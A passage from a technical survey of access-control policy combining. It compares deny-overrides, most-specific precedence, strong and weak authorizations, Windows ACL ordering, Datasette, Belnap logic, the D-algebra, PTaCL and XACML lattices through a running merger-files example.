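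### Making exceptions under deny-overrides

Defenders of deny-overrides reply that an exception belongs inside the deny. The company can test this on the merger files, assuming that it does want auditors like Dana to read them. (Letting the more specific rule win would not settle the matter, since neither contractors nor auditors are a subgroup of the other.)

The obvious repair is to narrow R2's condition so that it denies only contractors who are not on the audit team. Alternatively, R2 can deny all contractors except those on a list of exempt people. AWS's documentation often uses this second form. In *General examples* (2025), a rule that denies the use of data centres outside two regions exempts roles with names such as "Role1AllowedToBypassThisSCP". The ready-made deny rules in *Elective controls with preventive behavior* let the customer fill in exemptions.

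A more drastic repair removes R2. R1 no longer covers the merger folder, R3 still permits the audit team, and a new rule, R4, permits employees to read the merger files. The table gives the results with deny-overrides and deny by default.

| Version | Dana | Contractor not on the audit team | Employee not on the audit team | Who can create an exception for a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | Deny | Deny | Permit | Nobody, without changing R2 |
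| R2 covers only contractors not on the audit team | Permit | Deny | Permit | Whoever manages the audit team's membership |
| R2 has a list of exempt people | Permit | Deny | Permit | Whoever manages the list |
| No R2; R1 excludes the merger folder | Permit | Deny | Deny | Anyone who can write a permit |
| The same, plus R4 | Permit | Deny | Permit | Anyone who can write a permit |

Three versions give the intended decisions, and they differ mainly in who can admit another contractor. Narrowing R2's condition gives part of the legal department's veto to whoever manages the audit team. It also makes R2 depend on the team's membership list. If that list is offline, XACML's deny-overrides returns Indeterminate for a contractor's request, whereas the original R2 returned Deny.

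A separate exemption list keeps the veto with the legal department if legal controls the list, but someone has to remove Dana's name when the audit ends. AWS's version has a further weakness, because its example exempts a role by name in every account of the organisation. Anyone who can create a role with that name in any of those accounts could escape the deny, so the company also needs to restrict who can create such roles.

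Removing R2 comes closest to fail-safe defaults, because every exception is then a permit, and forgetting to write one leads to a refusal. But the legal department loses its veto, so if the IT department later restores the old R1, every contractor can read the merger files again.

None of the repairs covers an unforeseen emergency. Suppose Dana joins the audit team the night before a deadline and the staff directory does not yet show it. Under either amended version of R2, Dana gets an explicit deny, which the design by Ardagna and colleagues would enforce strictly. If R2 is removed, no rule covers the request, so that design would grant and log it, but it would do the same for any other contractor who asked. Logging cannot undo a leak of the merger plans, so the company might prefer to have two people approve temporary access.

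## Inherited permissions and the most specific rule

Under deny-overrides, the audit office can't give Dana access to the merger files by adding a permit. Many systems instead let the rule with the narrower scope win, so a permit for one person can be an exception to a deny for a group. These systems compare scopes using group membership and folder structure, which are also a common source of conflicts.

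### How one rule reaches many people and files

When an administrator gives a permission to a group, the group's members get it too, including the members of any subgroups, and a permission on a folder also applies to the folder's contents. This is usually called inheritance, or propagation. If the company has 2,000 account holders and 50,000 project files, R1 covers 100 million combinations of person and file. Large systems may contain millions of users and resources, as Damianou and colleagues point out, so nobody could write rules for each one.

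Actions can form a hierarchy too, for instance if permission to write to a file includes permission to read it. *Algorithms for Maintaining Authorization Base*, by Brooks, Marek and Truszczynski, gives an example with three users, seven objects and three kinds of access, in which 36 permissions follow from eight.

The person who writes a rule for a group doesn't have to keep track of its members. In *A Flexible Authorization Mechanism for Relational Data Management Systems*, Bertino, Jajodia and Samarati (1999) count this as a reason to support groups. But it also means conflicts can appear without anyone editing a rule. When the human resources department adds Dana to the audit team, R3 begins to apply to Dana and contradicts R2. The legal department and the audit office may have written those rules years apart, and neither rule mentions Dana.

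Administrators also need exceptions to inheritance so that they can restrict access lower in the hierarchy. Lunt (1991), in *Discretionary Security for Object-Oriented Database Systems*, notes that if permissions always spread downwards, anyone with access to an object near the top gets access to much or all of the database.

### Defining "more specific"

Under the most-specific-takes-precedence policy, the narrower rule wins. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati describe this as natural because it matches what administrators intend when they permit a group but deny Bob, one of its members.

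A precise definition needs a way to compare scopes. For subjects, s ≤ t means that s is the same as t or belongs to it, directly or through subgroups. For resources, o ≤ p means that o is the same as p or lies inside it. Both relations are partial orders:

- Everything is ≤ itself.
- If s ≤ t and t ≤ u, then s ≤ u.
- Two different things are never each ≤ the other.

The order is "partial" because some pairs, such as two overlapping groups, are not related in either direction.

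Leaving actions and conditions aside, a rule's scope is a pair (t, p), where t is a person or group and p is a file or folder. The scope (t, p) lies within the scope (t′, p′) if t ≤ t′ and p ≤ p′. One rule is more specific than another if its scope lies within the other's and the two scopes differ. The procedure is then:

1. Collect the rules that apply to the request.
2. Discard any rule if another applicable rule is more specific.
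3. If all the remaining rules have the same effect, return it. If both effects remain, the conflict is unresolved.

Suppose the company's directory lists contractors and the audit team as subgroups of account holders. R2 and R3 are then both more specific than R1, because each covers a smaller group and a smaller folder. The table shows the results for the same three people under two ways of settling any remaining conflict.

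| Who asks | Rules that apply | Rules left after step 2 | If deny wins ties | If permit wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, contractor on the audit team | R1, R2, R3 | R2 (deny), R3 (permit) | Deny | Permit |
| Contractor not on the audit team | R1, R2 | R2 (deny) | Deny | Deny |
| Employee not on the audit team | R1 | R1 (permit) | Permit | Permit |

If permit wins ties, contractors stay out of the merger files unless they are auditors, which is one of the two things the company might have meant. But permit would also win every other tie, including those where whoever wrote the deny rule meant it to have no exceptions. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati mention the other combination, in which deny wins when neither rule is more specific.

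### Where specificity fails

Dana's case is unresolved at step 3 because contractors and auditors overlap and neither group contains the other. Cases like this are probably common, since companies group people by employment status, department and project at once.

Two rules can also be incomparable even when one group contains the other. Suppose a new rule, R5, permits Dana to read everything in /projects. R5 has a narrower subject than R2, because it covers one contractor rather than all of them, but a wider resource. A system could compare subjects first, which gives Dana access, or resources first, which denies it, but neither order is right in general.

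The most specific rule is harder to identify when someone belongs to a group by more than one route. Suppose that R3 does not exist, so that only R1 and R2 apply to Dana. R2 is more specific, so the procedure above denies the request. But Dana is an account holder both as a contractor and as a member of the audit team, which R2 does not cover. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati describe a variant, most-specific-along-a-path, in which a group's rule reaches a person along every chain of memberships that connects them. A narrower rule blocks it only on the chains that pass through the narrower rule's group. R2 therefore blocks R1 on the chain through contractors but not on the chain through the audit team. Both rules still apply to Dana, so the system needs a tie-break. If permit wins ties, Dana gets the file because of membership in the audit team, even though neither rule mentions that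 team.

The variant makes sense if each membership is supposed to bring its own rights. But its result depends on how the directory records memberships. If an administrator also lists Dana directly as an account holder, that chain passes through no other group, so R2 can't block it. Such duplicates don't change the plain version's result, which depends only on who belongs to which group.

Another way to break ties is to count steps and let the rule on the nearest group or folder win, much as in the network management language Ponder. This adds nothing for folders, because each file normally has one parent folder and the folders above it form a single line. For groups, it can decide cases that specificity leaves open. If Dana belongs to contractors directly but to the audit team only through a subgroup, R2 is nearer and wins. But an administrator who adds or removes a subgroup while tidying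 the directory can then change who gets access, even though the rules and everyone's overall memberships stay the same.

The system must also determine whether one scope lies within another. This is easy with folders and listed groups but harder when conditions define the scope. Bertino and colleagues describe a database user who may see records of software projects but not of private projects. Some projects are both, so the system would have to compare the two conditions to decide which records to hide. Their model avoids this comparison by not allowing denies on records selected by a condition. The administrator instead writes one permit for software projects that are not private.

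Finally, specificity can give a clear but wrong answer. In an example from Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati, an organisation wants to keep consultants out of private projects with no exceptions. Under most-specific-takes-precedence, anyone who can write a permit for a single consultant can override the prohibition. As under deny-overrides, adding a deny never widens access, but it no longer guarantees that access is blocked.

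### Strong and weak authorizations

One response is to let authors mark which rules admit exceptions. The idea comes from ORION, a prototype database that stored data as nested objects. Rabitti and colleagues (1988), in *A model of authorization for object-oriented and semantic databases*, proposed a permission model for it, and a fuller version followed in *A Model of Authorization for Next-Generation Database Systems* (1991). Authorization is their word for a rule, which may be positive (a permit) or negative (a deny), and either kind may be strong or weak:

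- A strong rule beats any weak rule, however specific the weak one is.
- Between two weak rules, the more specific one wins.
- Two strong rules may not contradict each other.

If the legal department makes R2 strong and the other rules are weak, no permit can give Dana access to the file. If R2 is weak and R3 is strong, Dana gets access. Lunt shows that the labels can reproduce other schemes. Making every deny strong and every permit weak gives deny-overrides. Making rules about individuals strong and rules about groups weak gives a simple form of specificity, in which a rule that names a person beats any rule about that person's groups.

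The third requirement is the hardest to meet. Lunt proposes a tool that checks each new rule and warns the author if it would create a conflict. But if R2 and R3 are both strong, they conflict only when Dana joins the audit team, so the system would have to check membership changes too. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati add that the check may be impossible where a condition defines a group, such as all objects created before a certain date. They also object that two levels are too few for some organisations. Numbered priorities would provide more levels, but they think these would make policies hard to understand.

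ORION's way of spreading rules also had a drawback. According to Brooks and colleagues, who formalised the model, users get at least the access of their subordinates, and a deny spreads from a user to the user's subordinates. A company therefore couldn't deny a file to a manager while permitting it to someone on the manager's staff. Bertino and colleagues kept the strong and weak labels but judged ORION's treatment of denies unsuitable for a flexible system.

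In their own model, the owner of a table can let other people write only weak rules and keep the right to write strong ones. That would suit the legal department, which could let the audit office manage routine access and still overrule it. A deny also suspends a permit without deleting it, so the permit takes effect again when someone withdraws the deny.

Brooks and colleagues avoid conflicts by storing only permits. If Dana has access to a folder and an administrator withdraws access to one file, the system replaces the permit for the folder with separate permits for the other files. Dana would then not have access to files added to the folder later, because the permit for the folder is gone.

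### The Flexible Authorization Framework

Each of these schemes suits some resources better than others, so Jajodia, Samarati, Sapino and Subrahmanian (2001), in *Flexible Support for Multiple Access Control Policies*, let the policy author choose. Their Flexible Authorization Framework splits a decision into stages, each with its own options.

| Stage | Options | Dana's request, with one choice at each stage |
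|---|---|---|
| Propagation: which rules reach the person and the file? | No spreading; spreading without overriding; most specific; most specific along a path | Most specific: R2's deny and R3's permit reach Dana, and R1 drops out |
| Conflict resolution: which effect wins? | Treat a conflict as an error; deny; permit; neither | Deny: the deny remains |
| Decision: what if the earlier stages leave no answer? | Closed; open | Closed: no effect here, because the request already has an answer |

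If the author chooses "neither" at the second stage, Dana's request goes to the third stage undecided, and the default determines the result. A final stage checks the decisions against constraints, such as a rule that nobody may both submit and approve the same payment.

The author writes these choices as logical rules, such as "permit the request if a permit has reached this person and no deny has". The choices can vary by resource, so a tie can result in a deny for the merger folder and a permit for the staff handbook.

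Rules that depend on the absence of other results can be circular. If Dana gets access only when Lee does not, and Lee only when Dana does not, the rules allow two different outcomes. The framework prevents this by making each stage depend only on completed stages, a structure logicians call stratified. Damianou and colleagues, who reviewed a 1997 version of the language, report that a system can evaluate stratified rules in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the policy. They criticize the language for having no way to group rules into reusable units, which makes large policies hard to manage.

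### Windows file permissions

Windows attaches a list of access control entries (ACEs) to each file and folder. Each entry permits or denies certain rights to a user or group. Microsoft's *Why does canonical order for ACEs put deny ACEs ahead of allow* describes how Windows checks a request. Windows starts with the rights the user wants, such as reading and writing, and goes through the entries that apply to that user in order. If an entry denies any outstanding right, Windows refuses the whole request. If an entry permits outstanding rights, Windows crosses them off. It grants the request if none are left at the end.

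This is first-applicable, carried out separately for each right, with a closed default. Specificity comes in only through the order of the list. An explicit entry is one that someone set on the file itself, and an inherited entry comes from a folder above it. Microsoft's *Order of ACEs in a DACL* recommends this order:

1. Explicit denies
2. Explicit permits
3. Denies inherited from the parent folder
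4. Permits inherited from the parent folder
5. Denies and then permits inherited from the next folder up, and so on

Rules at the nearest level therefore override those from farther up, and within a level a deny overrides a permit. How specific the subject is doesn't affect the order. If the merger folder has a deny for contractors and a permit for Dana by name, the deny comes first and Dana can't open the folder. But if the permit is on a single file in the folder, it comes before the inherited deny, and Dana can read that file.

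An earlier Microsoft page with the same title, written for Windows 2000, explains that explicit entries come first so that a file's owner, not the folder's owner, controls access to the file. The legal department therefore can't enforce a ban on contractors just by putting an inheritable deny on the folder, since the owner of any file inside can make an exception.

The scheme depends on software keeping the list in order. Some Windows functions add new entries at the end, and Microsoft leaves it to the calling program to place entries correctly. A deny entry that comes after a permit for the same rights has no effect on anyone the permit covers.

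Microsoft's documents also differ about the order. Bagnall (2024), in *[MS-DTYP] canonical ACL sort order*, asked Microsoft about this while working on Samba, free software that works with Windows networks. In the specification for Active Directory, Microsoft's directory service, all inherited denies come before all inherited permits, whatever level they come from. Suppose an object's grandparent denies contractors and its parent permits the audit team. Dana gets access under the level-by-level order but not under the Active Directory order. The list does not record which ancestor each inherited entry came from, so an administrator cannot work out the levels from it.

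Whether an entry is explicit or inherited can matter even when the rights are identical. The Windows 2000 page gives the example of a disk converted from an older format that had no permissions. Existing files get an explicit permit for everyone, while later files inherit the same permit from the top of the disk. If an administrator removes the permit at the top, the old files stay open to everyone, but the new ones have an empty list, which denies everyone access.

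### Datasette

Datasette, an open-source tool for publishing databases on the web, uses a simpler form of specificity. According to Datasette's *How permissions are resolved*, a rule applies to a single resource such as a table, to its parent database, or globally. Rules for a resource beat rules for its parent, which beat global rules. If rules at the same level disagree, deny wins, and if no rule matches, Datasette denies the request.

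| Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|
| Global permit | Permit |
| Global permit, parent deny | Deny |
| Parent deny, resource permit | Permit |
| Resource permit, resource deny | Deny |
| None | Deny |

Datasette ranks rules only by resource, and every table belongs to one database, so the levels form a single line and any two rules can be compared. If the company kept its merger data in a Datasette database, with R1 as a global rule and R2 and R3 as rules on that database, R2 and R3 would tie and Datasette would deny Dana access. If the audit office put R3 on one table instead, Dana could read that table, and R2 would still cover the rest of the database.

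The closed default is less strict than it looks, because Datasette comes with global permits for viewing data. An administrator who wants a closed system has to turn them off or write narrower denies. Even the root user gets access through a global permit, so a deny on a particular database can keep root out of it.

Datasette does have one kind of restriction that no specific permit can override. Programs can use access tokens, which stand in for a user's login, and a token can carry its own list of permitted actions and resources. Datasette applies this list after resolving the other rules, and the list can only remove access. A program using a token limited to one table therefore can't read a second table, even if a rule on the second table permits the user to read it.

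## Algebras and many-valued logics for combining policies

XACML offers a list of named algorithms, and the Flexible Authorization Framework offers a set of options at each stage. Both include only a tiny fraction of the possible algorithms. If two policies can each return Permit, Deny, Not Applicable or Indeterminate, there are 16 possible pairs of results and more than four billion ways to assign one of these four decisions to every pair.

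Some of the missing algorithms would be useful. Li, Wang and colleagues point out in *Access Control Policy Combining* (2009) that XACML 2.0 could not express "permit only if both policies permit" or any kind of majority vote. The optional on-permit-apply-second algorithm now allows the first. Users may define their own algorithms, but XACML has no language for describing them, so programmers have to build each new one into every decision point that will use it.

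The operators "and", "or" and "not" are functionally complete, meaning that they can be combined to build every function of true-or-false inputs. If a similar set existed for policy decisions, a decision point could support every combining algorithm by implementing a few operators. Bruns and Huth describe this as the ideal for a policy language in *Access-Control Policies via Belnap Logic*. Bruns, Dantas and Huth had objected in *A Simple and Expressive Semantic Framework for Policy Composition in Access Control* (2007) that without a standard of completeness, nobody could tell whether a language had too many operators or too few.

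### Policies as sets of permissions

Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati (2002), in *An algebra for composing access control policies*, treat a policy as a set of permissions, each naming a subject, an object and an action. Their operators include:

- addition, which takes the union of two sets;
- conjunction, which keeps what the sets have in common;
- subtraction, which removes one set from another;
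- scoping restriction, which keeps only the permissions for certain subjects, objects or actions;
- closure, which adds whatever follows from given rules, such as "whoever may write may also read";
- overriding, which replaces part of one policy with the matching part of another;
- templates, which leave a gap for a policy that someone will supply later.

The merger files example shows how brackets change the result. Let A₁ and A₃ be the permissions that R1 and R3 grant, and let B be the set of requests that R2 covers. The expression (A₁ + A₃) − B keeps out every contractor, while (A₁ − B) + A₃ keeps out contractors unless they are auditors. Dana's request is in all three sets, so the first expression removes it, and the second removes it and then adds it back. The company can therefore write a formula for either of its two possible intentions.

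Union, intersection and difference can express any rule that decides a request by which sets contain it, except rules that permit a request contained in none of them. Bonatti and colleagues also compared the full algebra with first-order logic and translated its expressions into executable logic programs. The main limitation is that a policy can only permit. In the difference A − B, B only removes requests from A, so the final set does not distinguish a request that the legal department refused from one that nobody mentioned. *Formal Specification and Integration of Distributed Security Policies* (Mejri and Yahyaoui, 2016) keeps the sets but gives each policy two, one for what it accepts and one for what it denies.

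### Belnap's four values

In 1977 the philosopher Nuel Belnap published a logic for information that may be missing or contradictory. Bruns and Huth, in *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, use its four values as policy results. It helps to think of each value as answering two questions:

| Value | Is there a reason to permit? | Is there a reason to deny? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Yes | No |
| Deny | No | Yes |
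| Conflict | Yes | Yes |
| Unspecified | No | No |

The values have two orderings. In the knowledge ordering, a value is higher if it contains more reasons, so unspecified is at the bottom, conflict is at the top, and grant and deny are in between. In the truth ordering, a value is higher if it favours the request more, so deny is at the bottom, grant is at the top, and conflict and unspecified are in between.

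The operators come from these orderings, with one addition:

- x ⊕ y pools the reasons in x and y (the least upper bound in the knowledge ordering).
- x ⊗ y keeps only the reasons they share (the greatest lower bound in the knowledge ordering).
- x ∧ y and x ∨ y are the greatest lower bound and least upper bound in the truth ordering. They agree with ordinary "and" and "or" when both inputs are grant or deny.
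- ¬x swaps grant and deny and leaves the other two values alone.
- x[y ↦ z], the overwriting operator, gives z if x equals y, and otherwise gives x.

Bruns and Huth also express the first-applicable algorithm as an operator, writing x > y for x[unspecified ↦ y], which uses x's result, or y's if x is unspecified.

The operator ∧ differs from deny-overrides, although the two look similar. When an ordinary employee asks to read a merger file, R1 gives grant and R2 gives unspecified, so R1 ∧ R2 gives unspecified. With a closed default, the employee would be refused because of a rule that does not apply. Deny-overrides needs ⊕ followed by an overwriting step.

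Dana's request works out as follows:

1. R1 ⊕ R2 = grant ⊕ deny = conflict.
2. Adding R3, conflict ⊕ grant = conflict.
3. To give denies priority, apply [conflict ↦ deny], which gives deny. To give permits priority, apply [conflict ↦ grant], which gives grant.
4. To close the default, apply [unspecified ↦ deny]. This changes nothing here, because the result is already definite.

The last column of the next table uses a different formula, R3 > (R1 ⊕ R2)[conflict ↦ deny], which applies the audit rule first and falls back on the other two.

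| Request | R1 ⊕ R2 ⊕ R3 | Then conflict ↦ deny | Then conflict ↦ grant | R3 first, then the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana reads a merger file | Conflict | Deny | Grant | Grant |
| Contractor not on the audit team reads it | Conflict | Deny | Grant | Deny |
| Employee not on the audit team reads it | Grant | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| Employee deletes a file | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |

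The first two steps are the same whichever effect the company prefers, so it can choose after it has all the results. It could also leave some conflicts unresolved and send them to a person. XACML's deny-overrides and permit-overrides settle each disagreement as it arises, and the result doesn't show that there was one. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2011) suggest in *The Logic of XACML* that a conflict value might be a good indicator of badly designed policies.

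### The D-algebra

Belnap's values do not include errors. *D-Algebra for Composing Access Control Policy Decisions* (Ni, Bertino and Lobo, 2009) represents a result as the set of decisions that are still possible. A rule that evaluates normally gives a set with one member, such as {permit}, and a permit rule that fails to evaluate gives {permit, not applicable}. The three decisions (permit, deny and not applicable) have eight subsets, so there are eight values. The empty set stands for a policy with no rules.

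The algebra has three operators: union, complement (everything not in the set) and an equality test. The test returns the full set if its two inputs are equal and the empty set otherwise. Ni and colleagues prove that the three together are functionally complete, and that union and complement alone are not.

The proof also gives a method for building any algorithm that combines two policies. Such an algorithm is a table with 8 × 8 = 64 cells. For each cell, the method uses the equality test to build a small formula that returns the cell's value when the inputs match its row and column, and the empty set otherwise. The union of the 64 formulas is the algorithm. A computer can do this quickly, since the number of formulas grows only with the square of the number of values. The same method works for Belnap's logic, with unspecified in place of the empty set, overwriting to detect a match, ⊗ to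 combine the tests and ⊕ to join the formulas.

Formulas in a complete algebra can still be hard to read. First-applicable, which is one symbol in Belnap's logic, takes 13 terms in the D-algebra because the formula must handle every combination of errors. Ni and colleagues admit that it "looks daunting" and suggest that policy authors fill in the table and let software write the formula.

The set notation also reveals a flaw in how XACML evaluates a single rule. If an error prevents the decision point from checking a rule's scope, the rule returns Indeterminate, even if its condition is false. A rule with a false condition cannot apply whatever its scope, so the result should be Not Applicable.

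### Counting votes

Belnap logic can express a majority vote among three named policies, because their results have only 64 combinations and the recipe above can produce a formula for the vote. But an engine can't count votes in a list of any length by repeatedly applying one two-input operator, because the operator passes on only one of four values after each step, which isn't enough to hold a running count. *Globally reasoning about localised security policies in distributed systems* (2012) says that Belnap logic cannot express voting, but that claim should be limited to this second case.

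Ni and colleagues get around this by giving their operators a different meaning. The values become fractions between 0 and 1, union becomes addition capped at 1, and each of n rules adds 1/n to the total for its result, with separate totals for rules that fail. In one of their examples, four rules out of ten permit a request, three deny it, one does not apply, and two deny rules fail. Permits lead four to three, but if both failed rules had denied the request, denials would have won five to four. They therefore suggest accepting a result only if it would still win with every failed rule on the other side counted against it.

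Li and colleagues' policy combining language, PCL, uses the four XACML results and offers two ways to define an algorithm.

One approach uses a four-by-four table that gives a decision for each pair of results. The engine combines the first two policies, then combines that result with the third, and so on. If a policy fails, the engine carries forward each result that policy might have returned, much as in the D-algebra, but the author still fills in only 16 cells.

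The other way is to write conditions on the number of policies that returned each result. Write P, D, N and I for the number of policies that returned Permit, Deny, Not Applicable and Indeterminate:

| Algorithm | Permit if | Deny if |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | P > 0, D = 0 and I = 0 | D > 0 |
| Weak majority | P > D | D > P |
| Strong majority | P > D + N + I | D > P + N + I |

The author can attach a condition to Indeterminate as well. If none of the conditions holds, the result is Not Applicable.

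Li and colleagues prove that each method has a limit. The table method can express only algorithms that a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) can compute, which rules out majority votes when the list can be any length. It also cannot express "at least two policies permit", which needs more states than the four results provide. The counting method ignores order, so it cannot express first-applicable. Together, the two methods cover every algorithm that Li and colleagues considered natural. The team also built the language into an existing XACML engine. *A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2008) presents an earlier version with only the table method. It proposed counting with a stack, on which a permit and a deny cancel out, but the single stack could not handle strong majority.

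Systems that combine only results cannot implement most-specific-takes-precedence. A Permit and a Deny don't show an operator which rule covers the smaller group, so someone has to compare the rules' scopes beforehand.

### PTaCL

Crampton and Morisset's *PTaCL* (2011) uses only three basic decisions: permit, deny and not applicable. One operator swaps permit and deny, another turns not applicable into deny, and a third combines two policies with a form of "and". Together these can represent any combining operator on the three decisions. The language also defines precisely when a policy's scope matches a request.

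This led Crampton and Morisset to a problem that completeness does not solve. When one rule returns a definite decision and another returns Not Applicable, most combining operators return the definite decision. If Dana withholds the fact that R2 depends on, R2 returns Not Applicable and the combined result is R1's permit. Crampton and Morisset call this attribute hiding and say that earlier work on operators had not addressed it. However expressive the operators are, they can still compute the wrong decision if the requester has influenced the results they combine.

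### A lattice for XACML 3.0

The systems so far are general, but Ramli and colleagues wanted one that matched the XACML 3.0 standard exactly. They use the standard's six results, which include three kinds of Indeterminate. For each overrides algorithm, they arrange the six results in a lattice, an ordering in which any set of values has a least upper bound (the lowest value at or above all of them).

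In the lattice for deny-overrides, Not Applicable is at the bottom. One branch goes up through Indeterminate{P} to Permit, and the other contains only Indeterminate{D}. Indeterminate{DP} is above both branches, and Deny is at the top. The algorithm returns the least upper bound of the rules' results. With the staff directory offline, Dana's results are Permit, Indeterminate{D} and Permit. Permit and Indeterminate{D} are on different branches, so their least upper bound is Indeterminate{DP}, which is also the result of the standard's seven tests. The lattice for permit-overrides is the same with the roles of permit and deny swapped. First-applicable has no such lattice, because its result depends on the order of the rules.

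Ramli and colleagues check this against a second version, in which each result is a pair of numbers, one for deny and one for permit. A 1 means that the effect applies, ½ that it might, and 0 that it does not. Deny-overrides takes the larger number in each position and then applies two corrections:

- If the deny number is 1, the result is Deny.
- If the deny number is ½ and the permit number is at least ½, the result is (½, ½), or Indeterminate{DP}.

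Dana's results are (0, 1), (½, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the largest number in each position gives (½, 1), which the second correction changes to (½, ½). The two versions have been proved to always agree.

Ramli and colleagues then object that the earlier encodings do not match the standard. They complain that Belnap's logic has no value for an error. Bruns and Huth suggest treating an error as a conflict, or sometimes as unspecified, but according to Ramli and colleagues they do not explain when to do which. Either choice goes wrong for the merger files under deny-overrides. If an error counts as a conflict, an outage in the audit list locks out ordinary employees, as in XACML 2.0. If it counts as unspecified, an outage in the staff directory lets Dana in.

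Ramli and colleagues give a less convincing example. They quote a Belnap formula for permit-overrides that turns conflict into deny, which is deny-overrides even when nothing fails. If the last step is corrected to turn conflict into grant, a permit and an error give grant, as they should. But a deny and a failed permit rule also give grant, as if the failed rule had applied, so the objection still holds.

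Ramli and colleagues' case against the D-algebra is mixed. When permit-overrides combines a deny with a failed permit rule, the D-algebra gives {permit, deny} and the standard gives Indeterminate{DP}. Ramli and colleagues read {permit, deny} as a conflict and count it as a mismatch. Ni and colleagues invite this reading when they compare their values with Belnap's. But {permit, deny} is correct as a set of possible decisions. It is also more precise than the standard's value because it excludes Not Applicable, which is impossible if another policy has denied the request.

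But the recalculated tables in Ramli and colleagues' paper also show a real error in the D-algebra's formula for permit-overrides. Under that formula, two failed permit rules produce a firm Permit, although Ni and colleagues' own table gives {permit, not applicable}. The formula tests whether Not Applicable is the only decision the two sets share, when it should test whether they share it at all. If the company used the formula as printed, an outage that disabled both R1 and R3 would open the merger files to everyone.

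### Order and grouping

An algorithm is commutative if swapping two policies never changes the result. It is associative if combining A with B and then with C always gives the same result as combining A with the combination of B and C. The following table shows each algorithm applied to two results at a time.

| Algorithm | Commutative? | Associative? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides, permit-overrides | Yes | Yes |
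| Deny-unless-permit, permit-unless-deny | Yes | Yes |
| Only-one-applicable | Yes | Yes |
| First-applicable | No | Yes |
| Majority vote, taken in pairs | Yes | No |

The two overrides algorithms have both properties because a least upper bound depends only on which values are present. Li and colleagues note that an engine using deny-overrides can therefore save time by trying the deny rules first. First-applicable can give a different result when two inputs are swapped, as the pairwise tables in *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) show.

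Majority voting fails the grouping test, as Dana's request shows. The IT department permits it, the legal department denies it and the audit office permits it. A tie returns Not Applicable, which the closed default turns into a refusal.

| Who votes together first | Result of the first vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| All three departments | Permit, 2 to 1 | Permit |
| IT and audit, then legal | Permit | Tie, so Dana is refused |
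| IT and legal, then audit | Tie | Permit |
| Legal and audit, then IT | Tie | Permit |

When IT and audit vote first, their two permits become one, which the legal department's deny can cancel. Passing up each group's vote count instead of its decision fixes this, because addition is associative.

### Policies from several authorities

These properties matter most when no single author controls the whole policy. If every level uses deny-overrides, a company can reorganise its departments without changing any decision, as long as the rules stay the same. Under first-applicable, somebody has to rank the departments, and that person decides whose rules prevail when they conflict. With nested majority votes, whoever groups the departments can change the outcome without changing any rule.

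Mixing algorithms brings the problem back, even if each one is associative. For example, (IT permit-overrides audit) deny-overrides legal refuses Dana, because legal's deny overrides IT's permit. Moving the brackets to give IT permit-overrides (audit deny-overrides legal) lets Dana in, because legal's deny can now override only the audit office's decision. Most large XACML policies probably mix algorithms in this way, so their writers need to treat the shape of the tree as part of the policy.

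Belnap's conflict value helps only if the lower levels pass it up. Suppose legal and audit belong to a compliance division that settles its own conflicts in favour of grants. The division and IT both report grant for Dana, so the head office sees no conflict to resolve, even though its own rule is that denies win. If the division had reported conflict, the head office would have refused the request.

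Ni and colleagues give a formula for a common arrangement in which a company's chief security officer writes mandatory policies and each department writes its own. Access requires that no mandatory policy denies the request and at least one department permits it. They combine the departments' policies with permit-overrides, then combine the result with the mandatory policies using deny-overrides. This works if the mandatory policies can only deny, as R2 does. But if a mandatory policy returns Permit and no department's policy applies, deny-overrides returns Permit, and the request succeeds without any department's approval.

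## Properties a policy language should have

A complete set of operators lets an author write any combining algorithm, but other people still have to work out what the resulting policy does. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi looked for properties that make this easier in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (2006). They asked how a decision can change when a request contains more information or when someone adds a rule, and whether a reader can work through a large policy one part at a time.

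### The five properties

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi divide decisions into those that grant access (Permit) and those that do not (Deny, Not Applicable and errors).

- **Determinism:** a policy never gives two different decisions for the same request.
- **Totality:** a policy gives every request some decision, which may be Not Applicable.
- **Safety:** if a request succeeds, it would also succeed with more information in it.
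- **Independent composition:** the decision of a combined policy depends only on the request and on what each part decides about that request.
- **Monotonicity:** adding a rule or a smaller policy never turns a grant into a refusal.

A language has a property only if all its policies and combining algorithms have it, so one counterexample shows that the language lacks the property. The examples below use the rules for the merger files: R1 permits account holders, R2 denies contractors and R3 permits the audit team.

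| Property | Two rules that satisfy it | Two rules that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | R1 and R2 under deny-overrides: Dana always gets Deny | R1 and R2 under an algorithm that returns either result arbitrarily |
| Totality | R1 and R2, with Not Applicable when neither applies | R1 and R2 in a language with only permit and deny and no default: an employee's request to delete a file gets no answer |
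| Safety | R1 and R3 under permit-overrides: leaving out a fact never helps | R1 and R2 under deny-overrides: Dana gets the file by leaving out contractor status |
| Independent composition | R1 and R2 under deny-overrides: a Permit and a Deny always give Deny | A permit and a deny under most-specific-takes-precedence: the same two results give Permit or Deny, depending on which rule is narrower |
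| Monotonicity | R1, then R3 as well, under permit-overrides: nobody loses access | R1, then R2 as well, under deny-overrides: Dana loses access |

In a safe language, the company only has to keep false facts out of requests, but in an unsafe one it also has to make sure that no relevant fact is missing.

### Which languages have them

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi tested Core XACML, a simplified XACML without obligations, and three languages based on first-order logic. In the logical languages, each rule is a statement, and a request succeeds if the policy and the facts in the request together imply that it is permitted. FOL is the general version. Halpern and Weissman designed the other two, Lithium and L5, which restrict FOL so that a computer can evaluate policies efficiently.

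| Language | Deterministic and total | Safe | Independent composition | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core XACML | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| FOL | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lithium | Yes | Yes | No | Not stated |
| L5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |

Full XACML is not even deterministic, because the obligations that come with a decision can vary.

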